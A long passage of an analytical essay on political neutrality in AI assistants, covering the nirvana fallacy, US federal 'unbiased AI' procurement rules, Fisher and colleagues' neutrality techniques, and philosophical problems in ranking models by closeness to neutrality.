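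But the user asked one question and now has two answers, and a journalist who needs a headline still doesn't have one. The problem grows with the number of disputed choices. If people also disagree about whether to measure income or spending, and whether to do so before or after housing costs, there are eight combinations, and an answer that covers them all reads like a statistical appendix. Unlike scientists writing for readers they will never meet, an assistant can partly solve this problem by asking what the answer is for. If the user runs a food bank and wants to know whether people can now afford food, the absolute measure is the relevant one, and the assistant can just say that poverty fell.

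An assistant that gives a conditional answer must still choose which definitions to include. Elliott makes this point about national output. An economist can state exactly which definition of gross domestic product they are using, but they have still chosen it over alternatives such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. Similarly, someone who thinks of poverty as a lack of schooling and health care won't be satisfied by either half of the assistant's answer. For Menon and Stegenga, such choices are part of framing a question, and their ideal allows values to influence them.

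That exemption is reasonable for an ideal about scientific inference, but it leaves out much of what people mean by neutrality in an assistant. For example, a one-sided list of accurate crime reports need not contain a bifurcation point, and the choice between "undocumented" and "illegal" immigrants need not either. A developer who removed every bifurcation point from a model would make its factual claims acceptable to people with different values, but would still have to deal with its selection of facts and its wording.

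### The charge that the ideal does harm

Some critics think that scientists should not even pursue value freedom. Van Bouwel argues in *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality*, a reply to Alex van den Berg and Tay Jeong's defense of the ideal, that people who insist on neutrality "think away" the values in their work, and so never discuss which are harmful and which are worth keeping. Feminist, Marxist and Austrian economists, for example, are open about their values, while mainstream economists present their own approach as neutral, dismiss the others as unscientific and see no need to answer their criticisms.

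Van Bouwel adds that promises of neutrality lead to disappointment. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the public heard conflicting advice about masks and widely varying forecasts of deaths. Some differences came from choices about what to count, such as whether to include the effects of isolation and delayed medical treatment. Van Bouwel suggests that people who had expected neutral science concluded the scientists did not know what they were talking about.

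Menon and Stegenga can answer part of this. They reject the pretence that science is already value-free for much the same reason as Van Bouwel, and they can point out that scientists must find a bifurcation point before they can remove it. They agree with the philosopher Helen Longino that researchers with different values improve science, but they think this is because the newcomers expose hidden biases, which scientists can then eliminate. Van Bouwel replies that exposing values need not lead to eliminating them. Researchers who take different approaches to one subject may each answer questions that the others cannot, and exposing their values may simply help them understand better why they disagree.

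The two sides also read the historical cases differently. Menon and Stegenga cite primatology, which men dominated until the 1970s and where their assumptions produced mistaken theories about female behaviour. Brown replies that, according to many feminist philosophers, egalitarian values replaced male-centred ones, so the field did not become value-free. Scientists' claims to be value-free had only hidden the earlier values. Brown also blames the Lysenko disaster more on Stalin's repression of dissent than on values. These replies weaken the examples as evidence that values corrupt science, but they do not show that scientists who openly look for bifurcation points would repeat the primatologists' mistake.

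Both sides appeal to democracy. *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) attributes a democratic argument for value freedom to the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. As Brown summarises it, if the public does not see scientists as value-free, it will stop trusting them, and then nobody can use their work to improve society. Brown takes the worry about democracy seriously but cites evidence against the claim about trust.

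Van Bouwel argues that neutral methods do little for democracy if the problems of the powerful still determine what scientists study. On this view, scientists should seek out neglected points of view and help people develop them, not just tolerate those that already exist. In *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, Thoma (2023) also sees a conflict between democratic values and social science that guides policy. According to the German news service idw, Thoma wants social scientists to work from several value orientations at once.

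In the poverty example, a pluralist and a follower of Menon and Stegenga would probably write similar answers, presenting both measures side by side. The pluralist would then ask poor people whether either measure captures what they lack. A developer who pursues neutrality has good reason to ask them too, because their objections may reveal a bifurcation point that nobody at the company had noticed. If the company consults only its own staff, Van Bouwel's charge is fair, because the values the staff share will be mistaken for neutrality.

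## The argument that everything is biased

When someone complains that an assistant is slanted, a common reply is that every assistant is. This is true if "slanted" means anything short of fully neutral, but many of the conclusions people draw from it do not follow. These conclusions often rest on the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting an available option because it is imperfect, even though no perfect option is available.

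### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The term "nirvana fallacy" comes from a dispute about innovation between the economists Kenneth Arrow and Harold Demsetz. Arrow had shown how a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Arrow then assumed that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the best outcome. Demsetz replied in 1969 that ideal intervention might improve things, but that Arrow had not shown that any actual government would. He called Arrow's way of arguing the "nirvana approach", which later economists changed to "nirvana fallacy".

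Someone who takes the nirvana approach compares an existing arrangement with a perfect norm and concludes from any gap that the arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz wanted economists to compare the arrangement with real alternatives instead, all of which have faults. In a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (2021), he still allowed them to use an ideal, by measuring how far each practical alternative diverges from it and choosing the one that diverges least. By this standard, a developer may use the ideal of neutrality to rank models, but not to condemn a model just for falling short of it.

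Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three mistakes, which he called the "grass is always greener", "free lunch" and "people could be different" fallacies. All three have counterparts in disputes about AI. People who want a public assistant to replace a company's slanted one may not have checked that the public one would be less slanted. People who demand the removal of all slant may forget that this could make the answers less useful. A plan that requires human raters without political opinions cannot be carried out, because there are no such people.

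Demsetz criticised economists who condemned what exists for falling short of an ideal, without comparing it with real alternatives. People who say that everything is biased often skip the same comparison, but they do so to excuse what exists. They treat all models as equally far from neutrality because none of them reaches it.

### Three conclusions from one premise

Some people conclude that there is no point in criticising a particular model:

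1. Every model is biased.
2. If every model has a fault, nobody has a reason to criticise one model for it.
3. So nobody has a reason to criticise this model for its bias.

The second step fails because criticism might lead developers to correct a fault even if all models had it to the same degree. It made sense to complain about cars without seat belts when no car had them. In any case, some models can be more biased than others.

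The science writer Isaac Asimov made this point about scientific errors in *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989). A student of English literature had written to him that people in every century thought they understood the universe and were always wrong. Asimov replied that anyone who thinks believing in a spherical earth is as wrong as believing in a flat one is "wronger than both of them put together". A flat earth would not curve, a sphere of the earth's size curves by about 8 inches per mile, and the real earth, which bulges at the equator, curves by 7.973 to 8.027 inches per mile. People who thought the earth was flat were therefore wrong by about 8 inches per mile, and people who thought it was a sphere were wrong by less than three hundredths of an inch.

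Similarly, an assistant that refuses to write speeches for one party is more slanted than one that writes for both but gives one a slightly better opening line. Asimov could measure errors in inches, a unit everyone agrees on, but people comparing the slant of models often have no agreed unit.

"Every model is biased" is a fair reply to a critic who shows only that a model is imperfect and then demands a different one, because the critic still has to show that the replacement would be better.

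A different conclusion is that openly partisan models are no worse than models that aim to be neutral:

1. Every model is biased.
2. A partisan model's developer admits the bias, and a supposedly neutral model's developer hides it.
3. If two models are equally biased, the one whose developer admits it is better.
4. So an openly partisan model is no worse than a supposedly neutral one.

The conclusion follows only if the two models are equally biased, but the first premise is only that both have some bias. The second premise is not always true, since a developer can aim for neutrality and publish evidence of where the model falls short.

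Still, the argument is right that people can discount a slant they know about. Suppose a partisan assistant pushes its readers 8 points towards its party on some scale of opinion, and they discount 6, which leaves 2. Another assistant, which its developer advertises as neutral, pushes its readers 3 points and they discount nothing, so the partisan assistant misleads people less. If the developer of the supposedly neutral assistant published the model's test results, and readers then discounted 2 of the 3 points, it would mislead people less than the partisan one. How much people actually discount is an empirical question. Those who choose an assistant because they share its politics may discount very little.

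The most ambitious conclusion is that developers should give up on neutrality:

1. No model can be fully neutral.
2. Developers should drop any aim that they cannot fully achieve.
3. So developers should drop the aim of neutrality.

The second premise rules out too much. Critics of neutrality often propose that companies should be open about their models' values, or that the public should have many models to choose from. But no company can list every value its model has absorbed, and no collection of models can represent every opinion, so the premise would require developers to drop these aims too. A more plausible premise is that developers should drop an aim if pursuing another would have better results. Anyone who argues from that premise has to compare the results, which is what Demsetz asked for.

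### When the charge of fallacy is mistaken

People can also accuse a critic of the nirvana fallacy to avoid answering a fair objection. Suppose a company removes several topics from its assistant for schools after some parents complain, and describes the result as neutral. A teacher objects that the company has made a choice and should defend it. Replying that nothing is perfectly neutral doesn't address her objection, because she isn't rejecting the assistant for being imperfect.

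A critic may also be right that a less slanted model isn't worth the cost. An airline could pay experts to test whether its booking assistant discusses abortion even-handedly, but its customers would gain more if it spent the money on getting departure times right. A partial step towards an ideal can also make things worse, as economists who study the "second best" have shown.

Finally, there is no fallacy in rejecting an imperfect option if the critic has a better one that people could actually adopt.

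### LeCun's case for many assistants

In 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that nobody can build an unbiased AI system, because people disagree about what counts as bias and not because of technological obstacles. However a company adjusts its model, some people will think the result is biased.

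LeCun also expects AI assistants to mediate nearly everything people read and do online. If a handful of companies make those assistants, those companies' biases will reach everybody. Democracies dealt with the same problem in newspapers with a free and diverse press, and LeCun wants assistants to be similarly diverse. Companies would release their models openly, and any group could adapt them to its own language, values and politics.

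LeCun is comparing two arrangements that people could have, so this is not the nirvana fallacy. But his argument does not establish that diversity is the only solution, even if it is the only one he can see. The danger he describes comes mainly from concentration, so more assistants would reduce it. That does not give any developer a reason to tolerate slant it could remove. A country with many newspapers can still expect each one to report fairly. LeCun also accepts that some facts are indisputable and that a company can push a model so far in one direction that it gets them wrong. His example is an image generator that drew Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

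A society can also have many assistants while each person listens to only one. Fridman suggested that left-wing and right-wing voters would each choose their own model and become more divided. LeCun replied that open models could share a minimum set of guardrails that everybody agrees on, and each community would add its own. Such guardrails might keep the models from doing anything dangerous, but they would not expose anyone to the other side's arguments.

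In June 2026, LeCun repeated his argument at the United Nations and described a way to put it into practice, according to a UN transcript. In Project Tapestry, countries, universities and companies would train one shared model together. Each partner would keep its own data and exchange only parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Frontier · Sovereign AI*, from the AI Alliance, the non-profit coalition behind the project, reports that four sites, including ones in India and Australia, have trained shared models this way, which it calls "a first result, not a finished answer". The method therefore works on a small scale, but LeCun's hope that it could outperform the leading companies' models remains unproven.

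Sharing a model also brings back the problem of neutrality. LeCun wants the shared model to understand all the world's value systems at least at a basic level. If it understands some much better than others, the assistants built on it may inherit the difference. The partners would therefore have to make the shared model as neutral between value systems as they could, even if every assistant they built from it was openly partisan.

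Others accept that full neutrality may be impossible but still want less bias. In early 2025, a researcher who measures political slant in language models took this position in City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The researcher had found that models tended to use Democratic lawmakers' vocabulary, propose left-leaning policies and describe left-leaning public figures more favourably. The essay's proposals include selecting training data more carefully, requiring companies by law to disclose known biases, and having independent, nonpartisan organisations audit models regularly. Unlike LeCun, the researcher worries that a market of politically skewed models could leave users in echo chambers if they choose the models they agree with.

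The essay's proposal about training data is its weakest. Whoever removes slanted texts has to decide which texts are slanted, and the essay concedes that people share no definition of neutrality. Audits have the same problem, but if the auditors publish their questions and scoring rules, people who disagree can rescore the same answers using different rules.

### Neutrality in federal contracts

The United States government has made neutrality a condition of its contracts for language models. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". No model could meet the second requirement in every sense of "neutral".

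The next sentence of the order is less demanding. It bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A model that leans left only because of its training text is not neutral, but its developer has not broken this rule. A developer who deliberately built a partisan model and published its instructions might not have broken it either. The order also told the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations and to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions.

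Dismissing the order just because no model can be fully neutral would be a nirvana fallacy. Agencies will buy models anyway, and the order might lead them to buy less slanted ones. A better objection is that the order uses the word "neutral" while taking a side. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about how much these concepts explain. Suppose an official asks an assistant why Black families have less wealth on average than white families. An agency could accuse the assistant of promoting a dogma if it includes systemic racism among the possible causes, but leaving it out favours those who reject that explanation.

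Some of the order's other complaints do not depend on taking a side. In one of its examples, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images about people of other races. People of any party can recognise that as uneven treatment.

In December 2025, the budget office issued its guidance as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum, by the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that "woke" appears only in the title of the order, and compares the rest to how the government would treat high-risk contracts.

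Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, including the results of tests with prompt pairs (matching requests from opposing political sides). Vought accepts that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

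*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the memorandum bars no particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. This slightly understates the requirements, because agencies must also write contracts that they can end if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under those terms, a vendor could keep its contract by fixing the fault. This is a sensible way to enforce a standard that nobody can fully meet, provided that agencies and vendors can agree on what a fault is.

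### How agencies applied the memorandum

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft restored DEI as the example of a dogma, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Under the draft, a system "must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool", but contractors had only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure this.

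A revised draft of the GSA's AI clause would let the government test models with undisclosed benchmarks, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Secrecy stops vendors from training a model to pass the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is slanted. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The GSA then made some of the changes industry groups had requested. The new language would take effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. That month the Pentagon also issued guidance on buying AI in line with Trump's directives on truth-seeking and neutrality, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues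 guidance on AI procurements*.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a clause that is stricter than the order's ban on intentional encoding. Under the clause, a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", which covers unintended slant as well. Taken literally, this conflicts with the clause's own demand for accuracy, since a correct answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages one viewpoint.

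The department's enforcement is more lenient than its rule. Contractors must run tests "reasonably designed" to detect systematic bias, check each year that the model still complies, and correct any material bias at their own expense. If a contractor seriously breaches the clause, the department gives it time to fix the breach before withholding payment or ending the contract. For now, the department has exempted its management and operating contracts because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

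The clause does not define how much bias is "material". Suppose a contractor finds that its assistant gives one party the better answer in 6 per cent of prompt pairs and the other in 4 per cent. Neither the contractor nor the contracting officer could tell from the clause whether the assistant had passed.

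## What "closer to neutral" means

A contract that forbids only "material" bias implies that neutrality comes in degrees. In a passage of *The Morality of Freedom* that Fisher and colleagues quote, Raz likewise wrote that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Before people can call one model closer to neutral than another, they have to decide what quantity they are comparing.

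### What the degrees are degrees of

For Raz, someone is neutral if they help or hinder the parties to a conflict equally, so the obvious measure of closeness to neutrality is the difference between the help each side gets. An assistant that gives two rival campaigns nearly equal help is closer to neutral than one that mostly helps one of them, though the size of the difference depends on what counts as help.

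Iwasa explains that Raz distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties want only because of the conflict, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to the conflict, including food. A country that keeps sending grain to one of two warring states can be narrowly neutral without being comprehensively neutral. Suppose an assistant writes equally good leaflets for two parties, but handles accounts and travel plans much better in the language that one party's volunteers speak. Its help to the two parties is equal if we count only leaflets, but very unequal if we count everything useful to a campaign.

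Raz also distinguished people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold from their chances of adopting one ideal rather than another. An assistant could write equally good speeches for both candidates and still draw most undecided voters to one of them. Sadurski thought a state could realistically be neutral about the ideals people already hold, but not about which ideals they adopt.

The result also depends on the baseline, as in Raz's example of Uruguay. Suppose one party employs professional writers, its rival has none, and an assistant writes one leaflet for each. The assistant has helped them equally, but the party without writers has gained more, compared with a world without the assistant. If the assistant then does a little extra for the party with writers, it moves closer to equal gains but further from equal help. Degrees of neutrality exist only once someone has fixed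 a baseline, which may be how Raz could speak of them despite his doubts about baselines.

Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, calls neutrality a "gradable concept" with three dimensions: a policy's consequences, the justification for it and the intention behind it. Tahzib does not endorse neutrality as an ideal, but thinks this is the most sympathetic account of it. Critics of neutrality often attack neutrality of consequences, when its defenders meant only neutrality of justification.

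### Where a model can depart from neutrality

Consider a city that is about to vote on rent control, a legal limit on what landlords can charge. An assistant could favour one side in at least seven ways:

- Topic selection: when users ask why housing is expensive, it brings up landlords' profits but not the limits on new building.
- Framing: it describes the measure as "protecting tenants", or as "price controls".
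- Coverage: it leaves out people who want the city to build public housing instead.
- Strength of argument: it gives the best case for one side and a feeble case for the other.
- Refusals: it writes leaflets for one campaign and declines to write them for the other.
- Opinions offered: it tells users how it would vote.
- Effect on users: people who talk to it become more likely to vote one way.

People can check most of these dimensions by reading the answers, but they need an experiment to find out how the answers affect users. An assistant can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, it might never say how it would vote, yet use the landlords' vocabulary every time it describes the measure.

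It also matters whether we judge one answer, one assistant or all the assistants people use. An even-handed assistant can write a one-sided leaflet. A single refusal may favour neither campaign, but Fisher and colleagues point out that a model can become biased by refusing only one side's requests. If half the city's residents use an assistant that sides with tenants and the other half use one that sides with landlords, the city as a whole may hear both cases even though neither assistant is neutral.

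### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, at the level of the answer, the system or the whole "ecosystem" of available models. They compare the techniques by five criteria:

- Utility: users get helpful information they can act on.
- Safety: the technique avoids harm to users and others.
- Clarity: it is transparent and easy to interpret.
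- Fairness: it treats all viewpoints impartially.
- User agency: users keep control and can get the information they choose.

In the formal definitions below, M is a model, x is a user's request and M(x) is the model's answer.

| Level | Technique | Formal definition | In words | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The answer has no content | Safety, clarity, fairness |
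| Answer | Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The answer differs in meaning from a direct answer, y*, by more than k | Utility, safety, fairness |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The answer contains all m reasonable viewpoints | Utility, fairness, user agency |
| Answer | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The answer has a bias, i, and includes a description of it, b(i) | Utility, clarity, user agency |
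| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The answer stays much the same when facts about the user or topic change from K to L | Utility, safety, clarity, fairness |
| System | Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a model that shares their bias, j | Utility, clarity, user agency |
| System | System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | A model with bias i comes with a description of it, B(i) | Utility, clarity, user agency |
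| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k | The answers of the n available models vary by more than k | Utility, fairness, user agency |

Each of these definitions sets a condition that an answer, a model or a group of models either meets or fails, so none of them measures how close a model is to neutrality. Where a definition uses a threshold, k, someone has to choose it. Obviously slanted answers can also meet some of the conditions. If a user asks how much rents should be allowed to rise each year and the assistant replies with a history of landlords' misdeeds, the reply is far enough from a direct answer to count as avoidance. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a model meets the condition for uniform neutrality if it gives everyone the same partisan answer.

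The definition of diversity has a similar gap. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), four models at −10, −8, −2 and 0 have a variance of 17, while four at −4, −1, 1 and 4 have a variance of 8.5. By this definition the first group is twice as diverse, although it contains no right-leaning model and the second group is balanced.

Fairness is the only criterion that Fisher and colleagues describe as a benchmark for how close a model comes to true neutrality. They say that output transparency, system transparency and reflective neutrality do not meet this criterion. These may be worth offering, but they are substitutes for neutrality more than approximations of it.

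The entries in the last column are judgments that Fisher and colleagues support with arguments, not measurements. They credit refusal with safety, for instance, while noting that it could harm members of a minority who need to know their rights. Someone who gave that harm more weight would fill in the table differently. No experiment scored the safety of refusals. The 100 per cent that Fisher and colleagues report for refusals is the share of harmful questions that GPT-4o declined to answer. Dai and Xiao nevertheless describe the trade-offs as measurable and report that refusal achieved "100% safety scores".

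### What the evaluation measured

That figure comes from a test of which techniques models already used in their answers. Fisher and colleagues asked ten models, all from early 2025 or before, about voting procedures, universal rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories, and also gave them some harmful requests. They used a decision tree to help choose the desired response for each type of question. Questions about how to vote called for a direct answer, harmful requests for a refusal, and political opinions for several viewpoints. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, then labelled the responses.

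Nine of the ten models presented several viewpoints in at least 90 per cent of their responses on political opinions. The exception, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 69 per cent and took a side without disclosing it in 21 per cent. Fisher and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o came closest to the desired responses overall and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious.

This conclusion depends partly on which answers counted as desirable. The questions about universal rights were based on the United Nations' declaration of 1948, and direct answers were preferred on the ground that people do not seriously debate these rights. GPT-4o answered directly 65 per cent of the time, while Claude did so only 8 per cent of the time and presented several viewpoints in 69 per cent of its responses. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which some people do dispute, and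 an assistant that presents both views of this right is not obviously less neutral than one that endorses it. The labels for these questions are also unreliable. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 93 per cent of the time for voting questions but only 50 per cent for universal rights.

Even perfect labels would show only which technique a model used, not how slanted its answer was. For example, an answer that gave both sides of the rent-control debate in the landlords' vocabulary, and made a weak case for the tenants, would still be labeled reasonable pluralism.

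### Ranking models on several dimensions

Suppose that evaluators do manage to measure slant. They score three models from 0 (no slant) to 10 on three dimensions, with these invented results:

| Model | Framing | Coverage | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Model A dominates model B, which means it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the scores should agree that A is closer to neutral, whichever dimensions they care about most. But neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better on framing and coverage while C is better on refusals. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of models have no ranking.

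Such pairs become more common as evaluators add dimensions. If two models never tie and each is equally likely to win on any dimension, regardless of the results on other dimensions, the probability that one dominates is 1 in 4 with three dimensions and 1 in 64 with seven. In practice, a careful developer will probably do well on several dimensions at once, so dominance should be more common than that, but it is not guaranteed.

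Evaluators can rank every pair by adding up the scores, but they must decide how much each dimension counts. With equal weights, C has the least slant, with a total of 10 against 11 for A and 13 for B. If framing counts double, A comes first with 13, followed by C with 15 and B with 16. The choice of weights is a value judgment, even when the weights are equal. A campaign worker who needs leaflets will probably care most about refusals, while a voter who only reads the answers will probably care more about framing. The effect of equal weights also depends on how evaluators divide up the dimensions. If they score refusals to write leaflets and refusals to write speeches separately, refusals will count twice.

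People can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone thinks refusals matter at least as much as either framing or coverage, C is closer to neutral than A. C is 3 points worse on framing and 1 point worse on coverage, but 5 points better on refusals.

Evaluators can also do without a total score. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several scales, such as economic and social issues. They admit that choosing the scales is itself a political decision. Dai and Xiao want developers to keep many measures of neutrality even when these conflict. They argue that dropping a measure excludes the people who understand neutrality that way, and that developers who optimise a single score tend to get models that exploit its quirks. These are good reasons to publish all the scores, but a school that has to buy one assistant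 must still weigh them against each other.

### Popper, Miller and the weather

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with truth. If every scientific theory so far has turned out to be false, science makes progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Karl Popper called this closeness verisimilitude. His proposed definition, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), again relies on dominance, with true and false consequences as the two dimensions. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing true ones.

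In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. For example, adding the truth that Mars has two moons to the false theory that the solar system has nine planets gives the theory a new true consequence, but also a new false one, that there are nine planets *and* Mars has two moons. Removing false consequences fails too, because it always removes some true ones.

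Evaluators could face a similar problem if they treated every describable feature of an answer as a dimension of neutrality. Almost any change that removed a slant on one dimension would make the answer worse on another, so hardly any model would dominate another. Some philosophers responded to the proof by counting only a theory's relevant consequences, and evaluators likewise need to decide which dimensions are relevant.

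Tichý suggested counting how many basic features of the world a description gets right. Suppose that the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather makes three. Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. The same forecasts then look like this:

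| | Usual description | Errors | Miller's description | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | – | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | – |
| Forecast 1 | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast 2 | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast 3 | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The order has reversed, although the weather and the forecasts are the same. Logic alone does not make either vocabulary more basic. "Minnesotan" may seem contrived because it is defined using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could say the same about "rainy", which they would define as "either both hot and Minnesotan or neither".

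The same reversal can happen with neutrality, where the terms are not contrived. "Treats both campaigns alike" has the same logical form as "Minnesotan", since it means that an assistant helps both campaigns or neither. Suppose the ideal assistant writes speeches for tenants and for landlords, one real assistant writes them only for tenants, and another writes them for nobody. If an evaluator asks whether each assistant helps tenants and whether it helps landlords, the tenants' assistant falls short in one respect and the unhelpful one in two. If the evaluator asks instead whether each helps landlords and whether it treats both campaigns alike, the tenants' assistant falls short in two respects and the unhelpful one in one. If the questions are whether each helps tenants and whether it treats both campaigns alike, the assistants tie. Each pair of questions captures all the facts, but each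 gives a different ranking.

### Privileging dimensions by purpose

One reply to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" mark real divisions in nature, whereas "Minnesotan" does not. On this view, developed science is the best guide to which divisions are real. This reply helps little with neutrality, because scientists are not going to discover that framing is a more fundamental part of neutrality than refusals.

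Tichý replied that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, since possibilities that are close together in one are far apart in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unsatisfactory on its own, because people who used different vocabularies could not compare their results. Applied to neutrality, his reply would mean that every political camp had its own measure and that the camps never really disagreed.

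A more practical reply appeals to people's purposes. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, not whether the day will be Minnesotan. Philosophers of neutrality have made similar points about the state. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, argues that neutrality makes sense only in relation to a particular range of things, such as citizens' ways of life. Sadurski observed that in a dispute about banning obscene books, the state must be neutral about obscene books, not about everything that might be useful to either side.

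Patten also weights departures from neutrality according to neutrality's purpose. He thinks the state should be neutral so that everyone has a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of a good life. A departure is therefore more serious the more it reduces that opportunity, and especially serious if it stops people from fulfilling religious commitments. By this standard, an assistant that refused to help members of one faith write a prayer would be further from neutral than one that used a slightly partisan phrase about income tax.

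A purpose can also settle the case of the two speechwriting assistants. If the city wants an assistant that gives neither campaign an advantage, the one that writes for nobody is closer to neutral because it treats both campaigns alike. The one that writes for tenants is more useful, but usefulness is a separate criterion.

Once people agree on a purpose, some of the weights become questions of fact. Suppose the city publishes a voter guide and doesn't want the guide's wording or omissions to change how people vote. Researchers could show different versions to different groups of voters. If a slanted description of the measure shifted 4 votes in 100 and a missing argument shifted 1, the city would have a reason to weight that framing fault four times as heavily as that coverage gap. A landlord and a tenant could both accept this result, because it doesn't depend on which of them is right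 about rent control.

However, people may disagree about the purpose of neutrality. Some want an assistant to leave users' opinions unchanged. Others want it to show users the best arguments they have not heard, which will change some opinions. Two evaluators with these different aims could accept the same test results and still disagree about which of two models is closer to neutral.

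## When a partial step towards neutrality makes things worse

Evaluators who agree on the purpose of neutrality can still make a model more slanted by correcting one of its faults. Suppose an assistant answers voters' questions about rent control. It takes most of its facts from tenants' groups, which tilts its answers 4 points towards tenants. It also hedges more on claims that help tenants than on claims that help landlords, which tilts its answers 3 points towards landlords. The net slant is 1 point towards tenants.

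| What the developer corrects | Tilt from sources | Tilt from wording | Net slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Wording only | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Sources only | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer notices only the uneven hedging and fixes it, the answers become four times as slanted. Yet the new model dominates the old one, since its sources are no worse and its wording is better. A model can therefore dominate another and still give more slanted answers when the other model's faults on different dimensions offset each other.

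### The theory of second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a result about such cases, which they called the theory of second best. The best possible state of an economy, or of anything else, usually has to meet several conditions. If people cannot meet one, meeting all the others may no longer be the best they can do.

*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) illustrates this with an economy that produces apples, bananas and coconuts. In an efficient market, each good sells for what it costs to produce one more. Apples cost $3 a pound to produce and bananas $1, and both sell at cost. Coconuts cost $1.50 each to produce, but a monopoly sells them for $3. Because a coconut and a pound of apples have the same price, shoppers will buy both until one more of either is worth the same to them. But the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of a pound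 of apples, so people would be better off with more coconuts and fewer apples.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result implies that if nobody can break up the monopoly, keeping apples and bananas at cost may be a mistake. Suppose the government taxed apples and bananas until they sold for $6 and $2. Every good would then sell for twice its cost, so the prices shoppers compare would again be proportional to costs. If the government returned the tax revenue and people worked as much as before, the two new distortions would cancel the effect of the first. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, though critical of the theory's role in policy analysis, also describes how, where an economy violates two or more conditions, removing one violation may not help and adding another might.

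Lipsey and Lancaster overstated their result in their summary. They wrote that people can reach the second-best state "only by departing from all other optimum conditions", but Wiens notes that they had proved only that the second-best state does not necessarily meet those conditions. They also concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether meeting more of the conditions will be an improvement. The developer of the rent-control assistant therefore has a reason to check whether fixing the wording would help before doing it, but no proof that fixing it would be wrong.

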